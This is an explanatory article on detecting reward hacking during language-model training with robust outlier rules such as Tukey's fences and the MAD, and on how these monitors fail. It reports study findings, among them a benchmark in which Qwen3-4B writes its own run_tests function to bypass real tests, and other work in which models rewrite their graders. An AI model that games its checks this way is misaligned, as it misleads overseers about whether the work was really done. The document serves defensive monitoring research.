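Real scores may not fit either curve. Li and colleagues found scores with a normal tail but an irregular body, and the body determines the quartiles. The fence could therefore be closer to or further from the winners than the table suggests.

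### How light-tailed errors do damage

Independent normal errors cannot explain why the gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Gui and colleagues analyse true rewards that have an upper limit. With normal errors, the winner's expected true reward climbs towards that limit as n grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, it levels off below the limit. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually falls back to the average true reward of a randomly chosen response. In one heavy-tailed example, the best choice of n is only 11. Heavy-tailed errors could therefore produce a fall, but the reward models measured so far look light-tailed.

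Kwa and colleagues think the explanation is that errors depend on the true value. In one of their examples, true values follow a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores outputs with true values below −1 or above 1 exactly right, but it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of those in between. The error averages zero at every true value. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models, unlike the open ones, may have had heavy-tailed errors.

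Outputs that score above 1 then have an average true value of 0.74. Those above 3 average only 0.34, because 97% of them are middling outputs whose errors happened to raise their scores. The stricter cut-off therefore selects worse outputs, even though both cut-offs are far below the fence, which is at about 9.8.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes the same effect for problems with right and wrong answers. As n grows, best-of-n first helps and then harms if right answers have the higher average score but wrong answers have the wider spread. Suppose right answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Among 10 of each, the top right answer scores 2.5 on average and the top wrong answer 2.3. Among 1,000 of each, the averages are 4.2 and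 4.9, so the top score now usually belongs to a wrong answer, and it is well below the fence at 6.8.

Gui and colleagues ran six simulations in which normally distributed errors were largest for the worst responses. In four of them, the true reward rose and then fell as n increased. In the worst case, it fell by 1.94 standard deviations and ended below that of a randomly chosen response. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), which also drops the independence assumption, finds cases where errors with lighter tails make the true goal fall faster.

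Gui and colleagues tested 13 real reward models on five public sets of problems, with 32 responses to each problem. In six of the 65 combinations of model and problem set, all involving writing code, the top-scoring eighth of responses contained a smaller share of correct answers than the responses as a whole. With Starling-7B, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct one 16.5 percentage points less often than choosing at random. Starling-7B appears to be the same reward model whose scores for ordinary text had looked normal to Kwa and colleagues.

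They also tested whether the spread of the highest scores could predict where a limit on n would help. They calculated the chance that a randomly chosen case where the limit helped would rank above one where it didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. The spread scored 0.355, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, while a predictor that used the correctness of the top-scoring answers scored 0.983. A limit clearly helped in only nine cases, and a fence is not the same as a measure of spread, so these results don't establish how well a fence would do. But the spread failed because the shape of the scores doesn't show whether the top answers are right or wrong, and a fence has the same problem.

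### Small gains everywhere, and scores with a ceiling

Exploitation is especially hard to detect when it raises every response's score slightly. Gao and colleagues mention policies that learned to write very long answers even where people would have preferred short ones. Suppose a habit like this raises every score by one standard deviation. If the same increase in the average came from only 1% of responses, each of those would have to gain 100 standard deviations.

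With a fence fixed before training, the uniform shift would raise the share of flagged responses from one in 850,000 to one in 10,000. A real improvement of the same size would have the same effect. If the developer recalculates the fence from the current policy's scores, the fence moves up with them and the shift produces no extra flags.

A ceiling on the score can make the fence useless. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the lower and upper quartiles are 0.6 and 0.8, the fence is at 1.4, which no response can reach. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) studies such scores and uses "heavy tail" to mean that many responses crowd near the maximum. Hsu and colleagues model the share of responses within a distance u of the ceiling as u^(1/κ), where a larger κ means more crowding. At κ = 3, a tenth of all responses score above 0.999, and the fence is at 2.2. No single score can stand out, so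 their warning sign is the shape of the whole upper end. They estimate the crowding separately for each prompt and select more cautiously where it is high.

Kwa's forum post recommends a bounded reward as one way to prevent catastrophic Goodhart. A bound would prevent it, because no output could score 1,000, but it would also remove the outlier that reveals the exploitation. Many coding tasks already use a bounded reward of 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails, so a model that rewrites the tests gets the same score as a model that solves the problem.

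## Why use the median and the interquartile range to flag outliers?

An outlier rule measures how far each score lies from a typical score, in units of how much scores usually vary. The mean and the standard deviation could serve as the typical score and the unit, but both depend on every score in the sample, including the ones the rule should catch.

### How an outlier hides itself

Suppose ten responses score 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and so on up to 1.8, and then 9.0. Judged against the other nine scores alone, the 9.0 is 28 standard deviations above the mean. But including it raises the mean from 1.4 to 2.16 and the standard deviation from 0.27 to 2.42, so it is only 2.8 standard deviations above the new mean. A common rule that flags scores more than 3 standard deviations from the mean would miss it.

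A more extreme score would also go unflagged. If the 9.0 were 9,000, it would still be only 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, because the standard deviation grows with the score. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, credit Shiffler with the general result that no score in a sample of n scores can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean.

The proof is short. Let d be one score's deviation from the mean. Deviations from the mean add up to zero, so the other n − 1 deviations add up to −d. Their squares add up to at least d²/(n − 1), which is the total if they are all equal. The variance s² is the sum of all the squared deviations divided by n − 1, so

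s² ≥ (d² + d²/(n − 1)) / (n − 1) = d² × n/(n − 1)²

Taking square roots gives d/s ≤ (n − 1)/√n. The limit is 2.85 for ten scores and 3.02 for eleven, so a three-standard-deviation rule cannot flag any score in a sample of ten or fewer. The limit is 2.47 for a group of eight responses to one prompt, as in Huang and colleagues' runs.

Larger samples raise the limit for a single outlier, but several outliers can still hide one another, which statisticians call *masking*. If a second 9.0 replaces the 1.8 in the example, each 9.0 is only 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. In a sample of any size, if a share p of the scores sit at the same high value, they can be at most √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the mean. This limit is exactly 3 at p = 10%, so the rule misses any exploit that earns the same score each time and appears in a tenth or more of the responses.

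### Fences and the median absolute deviation

The usual remedy is to replace the mean and standard deviation with statistics that depend on the middle of the sample. If we sort the scores, the first quartile (Q1) is a quarter of the way up, the third quartile (Q3) is three quarters of the way up, and the interquartile range (IQR) is the distance between them. In the example, Q1 is 1.2, Q3 is 1.7 and the IQR is 0.5.

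John Tukey popularised rules based on these numbers in his 1977 book *Exploratory Data Analysis*. His "inner fences" are at Q1 − 1.5 × IQR and Q3 + 1.5 × IQR, and his "outer fences" use 3 in place of 1.5. He called values beyond the inner fences "outside" and values beyond the outer fences "far out". The upper outer fence in the example is 1.7 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.2, so the 9.0 is far out. Replacing it with 9,000 would leave the fence at 3.2, because the top score affects the quartiles only through its rank.

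Software packages don't all calculate quartiles the same way. The figures above use Tukey's method. According to the course notes *Measures of Variability*, the default method in the statistical language R interpolates between neighbouring values instead, which would put the fence at 3.0. The methods tend to agree in large samples, but in a small one, one program can flag a borderline score that another doesn't.

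The *median absolute deviation*, or MAD, is another measure of spread. It is the median of the scores' distances from their median. In the example the median is 1.45 and the MAD is 0.25.

People often multiply the MAD by 1.4826 to read it as a standard deviation. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the median, so the MAD is 0.6745 standard deviations, and 1/0.6745 is 1.4826. The scaled MAD in the example is 0.37, so the value 9.0 is about 20 scaled MADs above the median. Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggest flagging values more than 3.5 scaled MADs from the median.

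Both statistics remain standard tools. *Embeddings based Anomaly Detection for Cleaning Global Crop Type Reference Datasets* (2026) flags suspect training data for crop-mapping models when an anomaly score is more than 4 MADs above the median. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) presents a detector for high-dimensional data that projects the data onto one direction at a time and measures each point's distance from the median in MADs.

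### How many bad scores a rule can survive

A statistic's *breakdown point* is the smallest share of the data that someone would have to replace to move the statistic as far as they liked. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives large-sample breakdown points of 0% for the mean and standard deviation, 25% for the IQR, and 50% for the median and the MAD. No sensible statistic can exceed 50%, because beyond that most of the data are bad.

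The ten scores show what this means in practice. In the table below, each extra 9.0 replaces the highest remaining ordinary score.

| Number of 9.0s among the ten scores | Standard deviations above the mean | Q3 + 3 × IQR | Median + 3 × scaled MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 32.4 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 32.4 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 32.4 | 22.1 |

With two 9.0s, the fence doesn't move and the interquartile-range rule catches both. With three, more than a quarter of the scores are bad, so Q3 is itself 9.0, the fence jumps to 32.4, and the rule suddenly catches none of them. The MAD rule keeps working until half the scores are bad.

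This protection makes estimates of spread less precise when the data are clean. In normal samples of 20, according to Iglewicz and Hoaglin's figures, the MAD is 35% as efficient as the standard deviation and the IQR is 41% as efficient, so they need roughly two and a half to three times as many scores to match its precision. But if one of the 20 values comes from a distribution ten times as wide, the standard deviation's efficiency falls to 11% of the best available estimator's, while the MAD and the IQR stay above 40%.

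The generalised extreme Studentized deviate test avoids masking in a different way. It finds the value furthest from the mean, records how many standard deviations away it is, removes it, and repeats this on the remaining values. It then compares the full list of recorded distances with critical values. Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend it over fences for normal data because it detects more outliers. However, the user has to set a maximum number of outliers beforehand, which fences don't require.

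### False alarms on normal scores

The quartiles of a normal distribution are 0.6745 standard deviations either side of the mean, so the IQR is 1.349 standard deviations. The two upper fences are therefore at

0.6745 + 1.5 × 1.349 = 2.70 standard deviations

0.6745 + 3 × 1.349 = 4.72 standard deviations

The share of normal values beyond each cut-off follows from the normal curve. The last column below shows how many high scores would fall beyond each cut-off in a run of a million responses with no exploitation. It leaves out low scores because only high scores matter for exploitation.

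| Rule | Cut-off, in standard deviations | Share flagged, both sides | High scores flagged per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median ± 3 × MAD, unscaled | 2.02 | 4.3% | 21,500 |
| Quartiles ± 1.5 × IQR | 2.70 | 0.7% | 3,500 |
| Median ± 3 × MAD, scaled | 3.00 | 0.27% | 1,350 |
| Median ± 3.5 × MAD, scaled | 3.50 | 0.05% | 230 |
| Quartiles ± 3 × IQR | 4.72 | 0.0002% | 1 |

Flagging values more than three unscaled MADs from the median can produce about 18,000 times as many false alarms as using Tukey's fences at three IQRs. Tukey's fences start from the quartiles instead of the median, and in any symmetric distribution the IQR is twice the unscaled MAD. Three IQRs above the third quartile is therefore seven unscaled MADs above the median.

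The number of scores flagged also depends heavily on whether the MAD is scaled. A cut-off of 4 MADs above the median flags 0.35% of normally distributed scores if the MAD is unscaled, the same share as the inner fence, but only 0.003% if it is scaled. *An Open-Access Benchmark of Statistical and Machine-Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) compared scaling factors in a 3 × MAD rule for finding abnormal charging cycles in battery data. The standard factor of 1.4826 gave more false positives than one calculated from the 75th percentile. A report that a response was "an outlier by the MAD rule" is therefore hard to interpret unless it gives the multiplier and the scaling factor.

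### Where the multipliers come from, and when they fail

Tukey's 1.5 and 3 are round numbers that he used for a quick graphical display. In 1986 he, Hoaglin and Iglewicz published a study of how often such fences raise false alarms in normal samples of different sizes. Iglewicz and Hoaglin reprint some of the results as the chance that a clean sample contains at least one flagged value:

| Sample size | 1.5 × IQR | 2 × IQR | 3 × IQR |
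|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.8% | 9.4% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 23.2% | 8.2% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 36.5% | 9.4% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 52.3% | 11.5% | 0.3% |

The inner fence flags at least one value in about a quarter of clean samples of 20, so Iglewicz and Hoaglin treat it as a way to choose values for a closer look. They consider the outer fence a conservative test. Limiting false alarms to 5% of samples requires a multiplier of about 2.2 to 2.4 on the interquartile range.

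The last column falls as samples grow, even though more scores mean more chances for a false alarm, because ten scores give a poor estimate of the quartiles. Sometimes the middle scores happen to be close together, which makes the IQR far too small and puts an ordinary score beyond the fence. At the large-sample rate of 2 in a million per score, 0.002% of samples of ten would contain a false alarm, but the real figure is over a thousand times higher. The 3 × IQR rule therefore has its tiny false-alarm rate only when the fences come from many scores, not from the handful of responses that a policy gives to one prompt.

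In very large samples the inner fence has the opposite problem. Lin, Zhang and Tong (2025), in *When Tukey meets Chauvenet*, generated about 50,000 normal values and added two outliers. The 1.5 × IQR rule caught both, along with 355 ordinary values. They propose a multiplier that grows with the sample size n:

k = Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.25/n)/1.35 − 0.5

Here Φ⁻¹(q) is the value with a share q of the standard normal distribution below it. The formula is designed to give an average of half a false alarm per sample, whatever the sample size. It gives k = 1.5 for 72 scores and about 3.2 for a million, so Tukey's outer fence is roughly the right width for a long training run if the scores are normal. In the simulation, the new rule flagged both outliers and only one ordinary value.

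### Skewed scores

None of these rates hold if the scores have another shape. Exponential data, such as waiting times, pile up near zero and have a long tail to the right. If the probability of exceeding x is e^−x, then Q1 is ln(4/3), Q3 is ln 4 and the IQR is ln 3. The outer fence is at

ln 4 + 3 × ln 3 = ln 108

and the share of values beyond it is exactly 1/108, or 0.93%. That is about 8,000 times the rate for high normal scores, although nothing is wrong with any of the data. The inner fence flags 4.8%. Median + 3 × scaled MAD does worse still, at 5.9%, because the MAD treats the long side and the short side of the distribution alike.

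Lin and colleagues' rule corrects for sample size but not for the shape of the distribution. On 50,000 values from a moderately skewed distribution, it flagged 106, while the ordinary inner fence flagged 1,102. On a symmetric distribution with heavier tails than the normal, it flagged 90 and the inner fence flagged 1,104. Those are large improvements, but the target was an average of half a value. The crop-data paper handles heavy-tailed groups more bluntly, by never flagging more than 10% of any group. This cap limits the work of checking flags but doesn't make them more accurate.

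Hubert and Vandervieren (2008), in *An adjusted boxplot for skewed distributions*, move the fences according to how skewed the data are. They measure skewness with the *medcouple*. To calculate it, pair every value above the median with every value below it. For each pair, subtract the lower value's distance from the median from the upper value's distance, and divide by the sum of the two distances. The medcouple is the median of all these results. It is 0 for symmetric data, positive when the right side is longer, and always between −1 and 1. If MC is the medcouple and is not negative, the fences are at

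Q1 − 1.5 × e^(−4MC) × IQR and Q3 + 1.5 × e^(3MC) × IQR

If the medcouple (MC) is negative, the exponents become −3MC for the lower fence and 4MC for the upper fence. For exponential data the medcouple is 1/3, so the upper multiplier grows from 1.5 to 1.5 × e, or about 4.1, and the share of points flagged falls from 4.8% to 0.28%.

The correction can also lower the upper fence. This happens when the longer tail is on the low side, as it was for the Starling reward model. For example, a medcouple of −0.1 reduces the upper multiplier from 1.5 to 1.0, so the rule flags high scores that the ordinary fence does not.

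Verardi and Vermandele (2016), in *Outlier identification for skewed and/or heavy-tailed unimodal multivariate distributions*, describe several limits of Hubert and Vandervieren's method. Hubert and Vandervieren chose the exponents by simulation so that about 0.7% of clean values would fall outside the fences, and anyone who wants another rate has to repeat the simulations. The simulations covered only distributions with a medcouple below 0.6. The method also performs poorly on heavy-tailed data and on skewed data with a fixed minimum or maximum. Reward scores raise a further problem, because if exploitation is common enough to skew them, the correction will move the fence outward and make exploited scores harder to flag.

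Another approach is to transform the scores before applying the rule, but this can change which scores are flagged. Iglewicz and Hoaglin examine blood lead levels in 33 children whose fathers worked at a battery plant. On the original scale, the inner fence is 66, so the highest reading, 73, is an outlier. After taking logarithms, the fence corresponds to a reading of about 98, and no reading is an outlier.

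Whether a reward score counts as an outlier can depend on how the scores are expressed. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by a positive number, never changes which ones lie beyond a fence. This is convenient because the zero and the scale of a reward model are largely arbitrary. Other conversions can change which scores are flagged. Suppose the quartiles are −1 and 1, so that the outer fence is at 7, and a developer converts each score into the probability of beating a response that scores 0. The quartiles become 0.27 and 0.73, and the fence moves to 2.1. No probability can exceed 1, so a response that scored 8 is no longer an outlier.

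### When the spread is zero

These rules can fail when many scores are tied. *Public Policymaking for International Agricultural Trade using Association Rules* (2021), which describes an outlier check for trade statistics, notes that if more than half of the values are equal, the MAD is 0 and the rule flags every value that differs from the median. The IQR is 0 whenever Q1 and Q3 are equal, which happens if more than three quarters of the values are the same.

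Ties are rare among the finely graded outputs of a reward model, but they are unavoidable when the reward is 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing it. What the rules then flag as too high depends only on the pass rate:

| Pass rate | Q3 + 3 × IQR | Median + 3 × MAD |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | flags every pass | flags every pass |
| 30% | flags nothing | flags every pass |
| 70% | flags nothing | flags nothing |
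| 90% | flags nothing | flags nothing |

At a 10% pass rate, both quartiles and the fence are 0, so every success is an outlier. At 30%, Q3 is 1 and the fence is 4, so no success can exceed it, but the median and the MAD are still 0. As a policy learns a hard task, the IQR rule would go from flagging all its successes to flagging none of them, whether or not the policy was cheating.

Programmers sometimes add a tiny constant to the spread to avoid dividing by zero. This prevents a crash, but with a constant of 0.001, a pass would count as 1,000 units above the median. It is safer to check the spread first and skip the rule if it is zero.

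### Rare scores and bad ones

Even with well-behaved scores, these rules work only if the bad scores are few and far from the rest. Iglewicz and Hoaglin planted one value among 19 random draws from a normal distribution and repeated this 5,000 times. They used a fence that gives a false alarm in 5% of clean samples. It flagged the planted value 17% of the time when the value was 3 standard deviations from the mean, 56% at 4 and 86% at 5. With two identical planted values among 18 draws, the rates fell to 9%, 39% and 74%. These samples were small, but larger ones would not help the 3 × IQR rule flag a bad score 4 standard deviations from the mean, because its fence is farther out.

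A score can also be far from the rest for a good reason. Rousseeuw and Hubert discuss a cluster of 47 stars in which four stand well apart from the main group. These four were measured correctly and stand apart because they are giant stars. A fence flags scores only for being rare, so it would flag an unusually good answer just as readily as an exploit.

Bad values can also look ordinary. Lin and colleagues applied three outlier rules to 18 years of pay adjustments for senior civil servants in Hong Kong. All three rules flagged the 5.38% cut that followed the global financial crisis. None flagged the two pay freezes during the COVID-19 pandemic, because the other adjustments ranged from that cut to a 7.24% rise, and zero is near the middle of that range.

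Iglewicz and Hoaglin give an invented example with 20 measurements. Nineteen are between 7.36 and 7.92, and the other is 17.64. An investigation finds that somebody had set the instrument wrongly for four of the measurements, including the 17.64. The other three errors are among the ordinary values, so no fence could pick them out. The 17.64 is still useful, because tracing its cause reveals the faulty setting and, with it, the other three errors.

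## How is the rule applied to a training run, and what is done with a flag?

To use an outlier rule during training, a developer has to decide which score to test, which other scores to compare it with, and what to do when a response's score crosses the fence. The hardest decision is choosing the comparison scores, called the *reference set*, which supply the median and quartiles.

### Which score to test

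The simplest option is to apply the rule to each response's raw score, but raw scores are not comparable between prompts, so pooling them widens the distribution. Suppose the average score varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2, and responses to the same prompt vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. The pooled standard deviation is √5, or 2.24, which puts the 3 × IQR fence 10.6 above the overall mean. An exploit that adds 6 to a response's score would push it past the fence only 2% of the time.

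Centring the scores makes a lone exploited response easier to detect. If the developer samples eight responses per prompt and subtracts their average from each score, the fence falls to 4.4, and a lone exploited response crosses it 81% of the time. But centring hides exploits that several responses in a group share. If four of the eight responses are exploited, each is only 3 above the group average and rarely crosses the fence. If all eight are exploited, their centred scores look normal. Subtracting the initial policy's average score on the same prompt would avoid this, but the developer would have to generate and score extra responses.

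In games and other long tasks, the reward arrives in many small amounts, and the developer can test each one or the total for the episode (one attempt from start to finish). Suppose an episode has 100 independent steps, each with a standard deviation of 1. The total has a standard deviation of 10, so its fence is 47 above the mean. An extra 6 points on a single step is too small to stand out in the total. A habit that adds half a point to every step raises the total by 50 points, which crosses the fence 61% of the time even though no single step stands out.

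The reward for part of a response also depends on its position. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) rewards each segment of a response separately, and rescales the reward using the mean and spread expected at that position. Three cruder ways of rescaling gave lower benchmark scores and longer responses, as did not rescaling at all. The experiment measured training quality, but a fence that pools all positions would have the same problem, because a score that is normal at the start of a response might be extreme at the end.

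### How many fences, and how often to check

Only the upper fence matters for exploitation, but a lower one can reveal other faults, such as garbled output.

Some detectors use a narrow fence and a wide one. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) combines a narrow fence at the median ± 3 × MAD with a wide one three IQRs beyond the quartiles. If the MAD is unscaled, as in the paper's formula, a million normally distributed scores would put about 21,500 responses above the narrow fence and one above the wide fence. Reading 21,500 responses at two minutes each would take about 700 hours, so people could check by hand only the responses flagged by the wide fence, and only if the scores are not strongly skewed.

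Checking every score takes almost no compute. How often the developer recalculates the fence matters more, because small samples produce more false alarms. A fence from one large sample gives about two false alarms per million normal scores, counting both sides. If the developer instead recalculates it for every 100 responses in a run of a million, Iglewicz and Hoaglin's false-alarm rates imply that about 30 of the 10,000 batches would contain a false alarm. Recalculating it for every ten responses would lead to false alarms in about 2,600 of the 100,000 batches.

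A stretch of training without flags is not a reason to stop checking, because reward hacking can return. *When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (Wu and Tang, 2026) found a repeatable rebound pattern in both models studied, in coding tasks where the models could rewrite the program that graded them.

### Frozen and rolling reference sets

The reference set can be frozen or rolling. A frozen set contains scores from the initial policy or from early in training, while a rolling set contains the most recent scores as training proceeds.

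If the mean score climbs steadily from 0 to 5 over a run of a million responses while the standard deviation stays at 1, the frozen fence stays at 4.7. The rolling fence is calculated from the latest 50,000 responses, so it follows the mean upwards with a short delay.

| Responses so far | Mean score | Share flagged, frozen set | Share flagged, rolling set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.0002% |
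| 400,000 | 2 | 0.3% | 0.0002% |
| 600,000 | 3 | 4% | 0.0002% |
| 800,000 | 4 | 24% | 0.0002% |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 61% | 0.0002% |

Over the whole run, the frozen set produces about 111,000 flags and the rolling set about two. If the policy is really improving, all 111,000 are false alarms. If it is instead learning to pad every answer, the rolling set fails to detect this.

The rolling set can still catch a sudden, rare exploit. If 1% of responses start scoring 6 points above the rest, it flags most of them. Gradual exploitation is harder to catch, and Shihab and colleagues classed 67% of the cases they studied as gradual.

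One could run both rules together. If the frozen rule fires constantly while the rolling rule doesn't, scores have moved a long way in small steps. It would then be worth having people judge a random sample of responses, since the flags don't show why the scores moved.

*FITNESS* (Sankararaman, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2022) describes the same trade-off for anomaly detection in general. A detector that adapts quickly to new conditions also adapts to bad data, while a slow one raises so many false alarms after a change that people switch it off. The paper proves that the best length for a rolling window depends on how fast the data drifts and how many points are corrupted, which the user may not know in advance.

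### When exploited scores enter the reference set

A rolling set has another weakness. Once a policy learns an exploit, exploited scores enter the reference set and push the fence outwards.

Suppose ordinary scores follow a standard normal distribution, and a share p of the scores in the reference set are exploited and sit at +6. The exploited scores are all at the top, so the quartiles have to come from the ordinary ones. Q3 is the point with 0.75/(1 − p) of the ordinary scores below it, and Q1 is the point with 0.25/(1 − p) below it. At p = 10%, these shares are 83.3% and 27.8%, which gives Q3 = 0.97 and Q1 = −0.59. The fence is

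0.97 + 3 × (0.97 + 0.59) = 5.6

That still flags scores of 6. Once p reaches 12.7%, or roughly one in eight, the fence rises above 6 and the rule flags none of them.

Real exploited scores would vary, so for the last two columns below we assume they follow a normal distribution with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Share exploited | 3 × IQR fence | Exploited responses caught | Flags per 1,000 responses |
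|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8 | 89% | 9 |
| 5% | 5.1 | 81% | 41 |
| 10% | 5.6 | 64% | 64 |
| 15% | 6.4 | 36% | 53 |
| 20% | 7.6 | 5% | 11 |

The number of flags rises and then falls as exploitation spreads. There are about as many flags at 20% exploitation as at 1%, so a developer who watched only the count might conclude that the problem had gone away.

All of this happens below the IQR's breakdown point of 25%, because the fence only has to move from 4.7 to 6 for an exploit at +6 to go unflagged.

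Switching to the MAD, a seemingly natural replacement with a breakdown point of 50%, helps mostly because its fence starts lower. On clean data, a fence at the median plus 3 scaled MADs sits at 3 instead of 4.7, so it raises far more false alarms. It stays below 6 until about 30% of the scores are exploited, but if we widen it to 4.7 on clean data, it passes 6 when only 14% are exploited.

The ordinary variance is useful here because outliers inflate it so easily. The open-source monitoring tool in rlwatch's *Reward hacking proxy* skips the first 50 training steps, measures the variance of the rewards over the next 20, and keeps that value as a fixed baseline. By default, it issues a warning if the variance exceeds three times the baseline and a critical alert if it exceeds six times. In the example, the variance is 1 + 36p(1 − p), where p is the share of responses that are exploited, so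 the warning comes at 6% and the critical alert at about 17%, after the fence has stopped working.

A steady rise in the mean reward would not trigger this alarm as long as the spread stayed the same. But the alarm doesn't identify which responses triggered it, and it would stop triggering if nearly every response exploited the reward model. It also works poorly for pass-or-fail rewards, because a real improvement in the pass rate from 1% to 4% almost quadruples the variance. rlwatch's guide suggests a higher threshold for such rewards.

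### Keeping the reference set clean

Sankararaman and colleagues prove that leaving flagged scores out of the reference set can fail even when none of the data are corrupted. If the policy learns a required answer format and its mean score legitimately jumps by 10, the rule flags almost every new score. Almost none of them enter the reference set, so the fence never adjusts to the new mean.

The FITNESS method uses the largest set of recent data that still resembles current data. It provably handles both drift and corrupted points when the data are normally distributed. The proof assumes that few points are corrupted, so it wouldn't cover an exploit that has spread to many of the policy's outputs.

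Factories face a similar problem with control charts, which track measurements from a production line and raise an alarm when one falls outside set limits. *Improved control chart performance using cautious parameter learning* (Huberts, Goedhart and Does, 2022) notes that updating the limits makes them more precise but can make the chart perform worse if the update includes undetected faulty samples. *Guaranteed in-control control chart performance with cautious parameter learning* (Capizzi and Masarotto, 2020) delays the updates, which significantly improved detection of real changes.

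A delay would help in the climbing run too. Suppose the reference set is a block of 50,000 responses that ended 100,000 responses ago. The fence is then 4.1 above the current mean, which produces about 20 false alarms over the run. For 100,000 responses after a +6 exploit first appears, none of its scores can enter the reference set, and the rule flags 97% of them however widely the exploit spreads. An exploit that grew in small steps would still go undetected.

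Human checking can also clean the reference set. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) study a rank-based rule in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*. The rule counts the reference scores that are at least as high as a new score, adds 1, and divides by one more than the size of the reference set. It flags the new score if the result is 1% or less. If the reference set is clean and ordinary new scores come from the same distribution, this limits false alarms to 1%, whatever the shape of that distribution.

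Suppose the reference set has 999 scores, of which 50 are exploited and score 6. A new exploited response that also scores 6 gets (50 + 1)/1,000, or 5.1%, so the rule misses it. Bashari and colleagues likewise found on nine datasets that contamination generally made the rule miss outliers and did not add false alarms. If people read the 50 highest-scoring responses and remove the exploited ones, the figure falls to 1/950, about 0.1%, and the rule flags the response.

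Someone needs to read them, because if a developer deleted the top 50 scores from a clean reference set, the false-alarm rate would rise from 1% to about 6%. Bashari and colleagues saw the same kind of over-correction in their experiments. Their rule also needs a lot of data to be strict. It would need roughly 850,000 reference scores to match the wide fence's rate of about one false alarm in 850,000.

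### What to do with a flagged response

The developer can send a flagged response for human review, drop it from training, subtract a penalty from its score, or clip the score at the fence. Of these, only human review can establish whether the response exploits the reward model.

The guide to rlwatch recommends that, after an alarm, users read the responses, work out what the policy is exploiting, and then repair the reward or add a check that rejects the behaviour. This can correct the cause of the exploitation, including in responses that the rule missed.

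AI systems can do some of the reading. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave AI reviewers the records of six training runs and asked them when exploitation began. A specialised reviewer called RHDA gave the closest estimates. General-purpose Claude Code agents often noticed the exploitation but were inconsistent in identifying when it started. Some flagged it too early because of superficial signs, and others only after the shortcut had become dominant.

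The three automatic ways of handling a flag affect learning differently. Suppose a policy produces eight responses to a prompt, one that exploits the reward model and scores 6, and seven ordinary ones that score 0. As in Huang and colleagues' runs, training credits each response with its score minus the average score of the other seven.

| Treatment of the exploited response | Score used in training | Credit it receives |
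|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | +6 |
| Clip at the fence | 4.7 | +4.7 |
| Drop | none | none |
| Subtract 12 | −6 | −6 |

Clipping the reward of a flagged response makes the exploit slightly less rewarding, dropping the response removes it from training, and a large enough penalty trains the policy to avoid the exploit. The choice matters most for the exploited responses that the rule misses. If the developer drops the 89% that the rule catches, the other 11% still receive full reward, so the exploit still spreads, but more slowly. A penalty on the caught responses can outweigh the reward for the missed ones. But if the rule flags a good response by mistake, dropping it loses only one training example, whereas penalising it trains the policy to avoid a good answer.

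Some training methods already drop outliers for other reasons. *R1-Reward* (2025) standardises the credit each response receives and keeps only values within three standard deviations of the mean, to make training more stable. If the values were normally distributed, this would drop about 2,700 responses in a million, including both high and low values.

### Clipping

Clipping is most useful against very large scoring errors. In the earlier example of an output mistakenly scored at 1,000, a clip at 4.7 would cut the policy's average gain from 10 points to 0.047. The developer should record the original score before clipping it, so that the outlier stays visible.

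Developers usually clip rewards to stabilise training. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) recommends controlling instability at the level of the reward. For image generators, *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (2024) subtracts a moving average from each score, divides by the moving 90th percentile of the differences, and caps the result at 1. About one score in ten reaches the cap at any stage of training, so an excellent image and one that exploits the reward model can receive the same reward.

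The exact clipping limits may not matter much for ordinary performance. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested five clipping ranges and no clipping on school maths problems. Accuracy ranged from 52% to 58% with no clear trend, and training without clipping tied for the best result, but the experiment did not measure exploitation. *IR³* (2026), which proposes a more targeted remedy, groups reward clipping with methods that apply indiscriminately, without identifying which features cause the exploitation.

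### Penalties against dropping: a coding benchmark

The most direct comparison of penalties and dropping comes from a benchmark in which Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, solves programming problems. The first version appeared in December 2025, and *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) extended it.

The model earns 3 points if its program passes the tests and 0.5 points if its code is in an acceptable form. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests will evaluate the program. The model can exploit this by writing its own run_tests, which replaces the real tests.

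The first version used 200 training steps and three runs per setting. Before training, the model used or tried to use the loophole in 0.09% of responses. Without intervention, the model found the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps in every run, and the trained models exploited it about 79% of the time.

The researchers then added monitors that classified each response as exploited or not. They either penalised flagged responses by 3 points or dropped them, which they call screening. With a perfect monitor, the penalty reduced exploitation to about 0%, and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Both methods produced models that were better at programming than those trained without the loophole. Screening left slightly more exploitation, probably because the model could still earn credit for programs that solved the problem and also overwrote the tests, which reinforced the overwriting.

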